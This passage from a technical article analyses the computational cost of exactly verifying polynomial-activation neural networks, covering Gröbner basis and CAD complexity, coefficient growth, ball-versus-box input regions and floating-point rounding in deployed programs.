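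Davenport and England (2016) explain in *Need Polynomial Systems be Doubly-exponential?* that this result is less discouraging than it sounds. Later work by Mayr and Stephan Ritscher showed that the growth is doubly exponential only in the dimension of the solution set, and singly exponential in the number of variables. If a system has finitely many solutions, that dimension is 0 and the doubly exponential part disappears. This is a good reason to verify a network through its critical points, which are usually finite in number, instead of computing with the whole region.

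The finite-input case also avoids the worst behaviour. According to *Quantifier Elimination over Finite Fields Using Gröbner Bases* (2011), adding the field equations over a field with q elements limits the computation to q^O(n). For 0/1 inputs, this is comparable to listing every input, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

We can estimate the amount of computation more precisely from the matrices that F4 and F5 reduce. These have at most one column for each monomial up to the highest degree the calculation reaches. *On Hilbert-Poincaré series of affine semi-regular polynomial sequences and related Gröbner bases* (2024) estimates the number of arithmetic operations as N^ω, where N is the number of those monomials and ω is 3 for ordinary elimination and lower for faster methods. The highest degree is hard to know without running the calculation, but well-behaved systems have a simple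 bound. Bardet, Faugère and Salvy (2013), in *On the Complexity of the F5 Gröbner basis Algorithm*, give it as 1 plus the sum of the dᵢ − 1, where dᵢ is the degree of equation i.

For eight equations of degree 4 in eight unknowns, the degree limit is 25. Ordinary elimination on the roughly 13.9 million monomials up to that degree would take around 3 × 10²¹ operations. Bardet and colleagues prove a better bound for F5 that grows like 2^(7.44n) for n such equations in n unknowns. Ignoring smaller factors, this gives about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations for eight unknowns and 6 × 10⁴⁴ for twenty. Each extra unknown multiplies the work by about 170, or by about 20 if the equations are quadratic.

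Their experiments suggest that F5 does better than this bound in practice. They also dispute the belief that Gröbner bases are useless "beyond toy examples", and mention a cryptographic challenge in which the method solved 80 equations in 80 unknowns. But those equations were over a finite field and had hidden structure that kept the degree low. Equations built from trained weights are unlikely to have similar structure.

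CAD has a worse bound. For m polynomials of degree at most d in each of n variables, Davenport and England give the main term in the number of cells as

(2d)^(2ⁿ−1) · m^(2ⁿ−1) · 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹−1).

For two polynomials of degree 2, this is 1,024 with two variables, about 17 million with three and 4.5 × 10¹⁵ with four. This growth can occur even when there are finitely many solutions, but equations can reduce it. If CAD can use ℓ suitable equations, the exponent 2ⁿ falls to roughly 2ⁿ⁻ˡ. Davenport and England use Gröbner bases to derive some of these equations. In a network with one equation per neuron, using these equations could at best remove the hidden units from the exponent, which substitution also does.

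### Numbers that keep getting longer

These estimates count each multiplication as one operation, but exact fractions take longer to multiply as they grow. Suppose the weights and biases have b decimal places. Multiplying by a weight adds b places and squaring doubles them, so after s squaring layers and an output layer, the coefficients of the expanded polynomial can have

b(2^(s+1) − 1)

decimal places. With two-place weights, this gives 6 places after one squaring layer and 126 after five.

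The problem remains even if we never expand the polynomial. A chain of 40 squaring units starting from 2 ends with 2^(2^40), which has more than a trillion binary digits, so a verifier may be unable to write down the exact output for even one input. Deciding whether such an output is positive is equivalent to PosSLP, the problem of finding the sign of a number produced by a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications. Schaefer and colleagues list PosSLP among the problems in ∃ℝ that nobody has placed in NP. In a ReLU network, by contrast, each layer adds only b decimal places, so checking a counterexample stays easy.

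Eliminating variables makes coefficients even longer; the earlier lexicographic basis had 22-digit coefficients. Programs often reduce this work by computing modulo several primes, where coefficients cannot grow, and then reconstructing the fractions. A badly chosen prime can give a misleading result, so a proof needs a final check in exact arithmetic. If the result includes cofactors, multiplying them out is enough for this check.

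### How small a network has to be

After substitution, s layers of degree d leave one polynomial of degree D = d^s in the n inputs, regardless of layer width. The largest possible number of terms depends only on n and D, so a wider network takes longer to expand but doesn't produce a larger algebraic problem. Davenport and England point out that for a fixed number of variables, the running time of both Gröbner bases and CAD is polynomial in the degree and the length of the coefficients. Verification therefore takes polynomial time when n and D are fixed. The worst-case results above depend on letting the number of inputs or the depth increase.

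"Small" should therefore mean few inputs and low total degree, even if the network has many neurons. The table shows the growth for networks with two wide squaring layers (D = 4). It lists the number of complex critical points of the distance from a typical input to the decision boundary. The last column gives the same count for a single squaring layer.

| Inputs | Possible monomials, D = 4 | Critical points, D = 4 | Critical points, one squaring layer |
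|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 126 | 484 | 10 |
| 8 | 495 | 13,120 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 118,096 | 20 |
| 20 | 10,626 | about 7 billion | 40 |
| 784 | about 16 billion | about 2 × 10³⁷⁴ | 1,568 |

In the experiments by Alexandr and colleagues, homotopy continuation found about 170 solutions a second on cubic networks with ten hidden units. At that rate, finding the 13,120 solutions for eight input variables would take just over a minute, and finding the 7 billion for twenty would take 16 months, for one input point and one competing class. Exact methods reach their limit sooner. Converting a Gröbner basis to lexicographic order with FGLM takes on the order of nδ³ operations, where n is the number of input variables and δ is the number of solutions. That is about 2 × 10¹³ operations for eight variables and 7 × 10³⁰ for twenty, without allowing for long coefficients. With a total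 degree of 4, exact methods therefore look possible for eight variables but not for twenty. With 784 variables, just storing the expanded polynomial would be difficult.

A narrow first layer changes which row applies. If a network has 784 inputs but only five units in its first layer, the row for five inputs gives an upper bound for Euclidean distance. That bound doesn't hold when the limit is on each pixel, because such a limit treats all 784 inputs separately.

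### Balls are easy for quadratic networks and boxes are not

With a single squaring layer, the shape of the input region can matter more than the number of inputs. We can test this on the running example, y = 4x₁x₂, by asking for its smallest output on the disc of radius 1 around (3, 1). Lagrange's equations for a point on the edge are

4x₂ + 2μ(x₁ − 3) = 0
4x₁ + 2μ(x₂ − 1) = 0.

Substituting their solution into the equation of the circle leaves one equation in μ, as in the earlier shortcut for decision boundaries:

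32/(μ + 2)² + 8/(μ − 2)² = 1.

The equation has other roots, but the global minimum belongs to the one with μ > 2. On that side the left-hand side falls steadily from infinity to 0, so there is exactly one such root, μ = 6. It gives the point (3, 0), where y = 0. The root also provides a certificate:

4x₁x₂ = 6(1 − (x₁ − 3)² − (x₂ − 1)²) + 4(x₁ − 3)² + 4x₂² + 2(x₁ + x₂ − 3)².

The first bracket is nonnegative on the disc and the other terms are squares, so y is never negative there.

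The same method works for any number of inputs. The equation has at most one term for each eigenvalue of the quadratic part, but μ is still its only unknown. With 784 inputs, computing the eigenvalues takes well under a second. A program must separately handle the special cases where the minimum lies inside the ball or where the term that goes to infinity is missing from the equation.

Verification over a box of inputs is NP-hard even for a network with one squaring layer. Any graph can be turned into such a network by giving each vertex an input between −1 and 1 and each edge a unit that computes ((xᵢ − xⱼ)/2)². The output y is the sum of these units. Because y is convex, it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where every input is −1 or 1. Each edge then contributes 1 if its ends have different signs and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is the largest number of edges that can run between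 two groups when the vertices are split in two. Computing this number is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

For a triangle, the maximum is 2, because two of the three points must be in the same group. The ball of radius √3 around the origin contains the box, and the maximum over the ball is 2.25. A ball can therefore give a quick upper bound for a box, but usually not the exact answer. Some boxes can still be solved exactly despite the hardness result. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, Gurobi found exact answers for quadratic networks on boxes with 3,072 inputs.

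For ReLU networks, boxes are more convenient because they keep every constraint linear. Wurm proves that deciding ReLU robustness on a box is co-NP-complete, and suggests that other distances, including Euclidean, raise the complexity from the level of NP to that of ∃ℝ. This seems too pessimistic for classification with Euclidean distance, because fixing which neurons are active again leaves a convex quadratic program. Such programs can be solved exactly in polynomial time, so a violation still has a short proof.

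### The deployed program rounds

An exact proof doesn't cover rounding in the program that runs the network. Suppose a computer evaluates the running example at (1.26, 0.001), keeping three significant digits. The exact output is 0.00504, which is positive. But the inputs to the hidden units, 1.261 and 1.259, both round to 1.26, so the hidden units are equal and the computed output is 0.

Many processors can also multiply and subtract in one operation, rounding only once at the end. If our processor does this for the first hidden unit, it subtracts the rounded square, 1.59, from the exact square, 1.5876, and outputs −0.0024, which has the wrong sign. Changing the order in which a program adds numbers can have a similar effect, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input on different hardware.

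Rounding errors also affect trained networks. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard chose images that a complete verifier could only just certify as robust. They then found altered versions of those images, within the certified distance, that the network misclassified when it ran in floating-point arithmetic.

One solution is to prove the property with a margin larger than the rounding error. Let u be the largest relative error of one rounded operation. In the running example, each hidden unit has a relative error of about 3u, because squaring doubles the error of the sum and then adds one more rounding. When both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the two units' outputs sum to at most 4, so their errors total at most about 12u. The final subtraction adds at most 4u, for a total of about 16u.

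| Number format | Relative error u | Error bound for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16-bit (half precision) | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.008 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.06 |

With rounding error included, an exact proof that y ≤ 4 shows that a 32-bit program outputs at most about 4.000001. For a classifier, it is enough to prove that the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than twice the error bound. In larger networks these bounds overestimate the error, because each neuron adds many rounded products and every squaring layer doubles the relative error in its input. Encrypted networks need an additional margin because CKKS arithmetic is itself approximate.

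We can also include the rounding in the algebra. If every operation multiplies its exact result by 1 + δ, where δ is an unknown number between −u and u, the running example becomes

y = ((x₁ + x₂)²(1 + δ₁)²(1 + δ₂) − (x₁ − x₂)²(1 + δ₃)²(1 + δ₄))(1 + δ₅).

This is still a polynomial, and a bound that holds for all permitted δ also holds for the program, provided no number becomes too large or too small for its format. But the number of variables has risen from two to seven, a serious increase for CAD. The equation also allows combinations of errors that never occur, so a true property of the program can fail the test.

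Another approach is to verify the program's code, including its actual rounding rules. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight software verifiers on 912 such problems. On average, they solved about 11% correctly and gave wrong answers on about 3%, so these tools are not yet a reliable alternative.

For very shallow networks, the simplest option may be to avoid rounding. Suppose a network has 784 inputs with whole-number values from 0 to 255, one layer of 100 squaring units, 8-bit integer weights and no biases. The input to each squaring unit is at most about 26 million in absolute value, and the final scores fit in a 64-bit integer. A program that uses 64-bit integers therefore computes exactly the polynomial that the verifier analysed. A second squaring layer would roughly double the number of digits and require longer integers.
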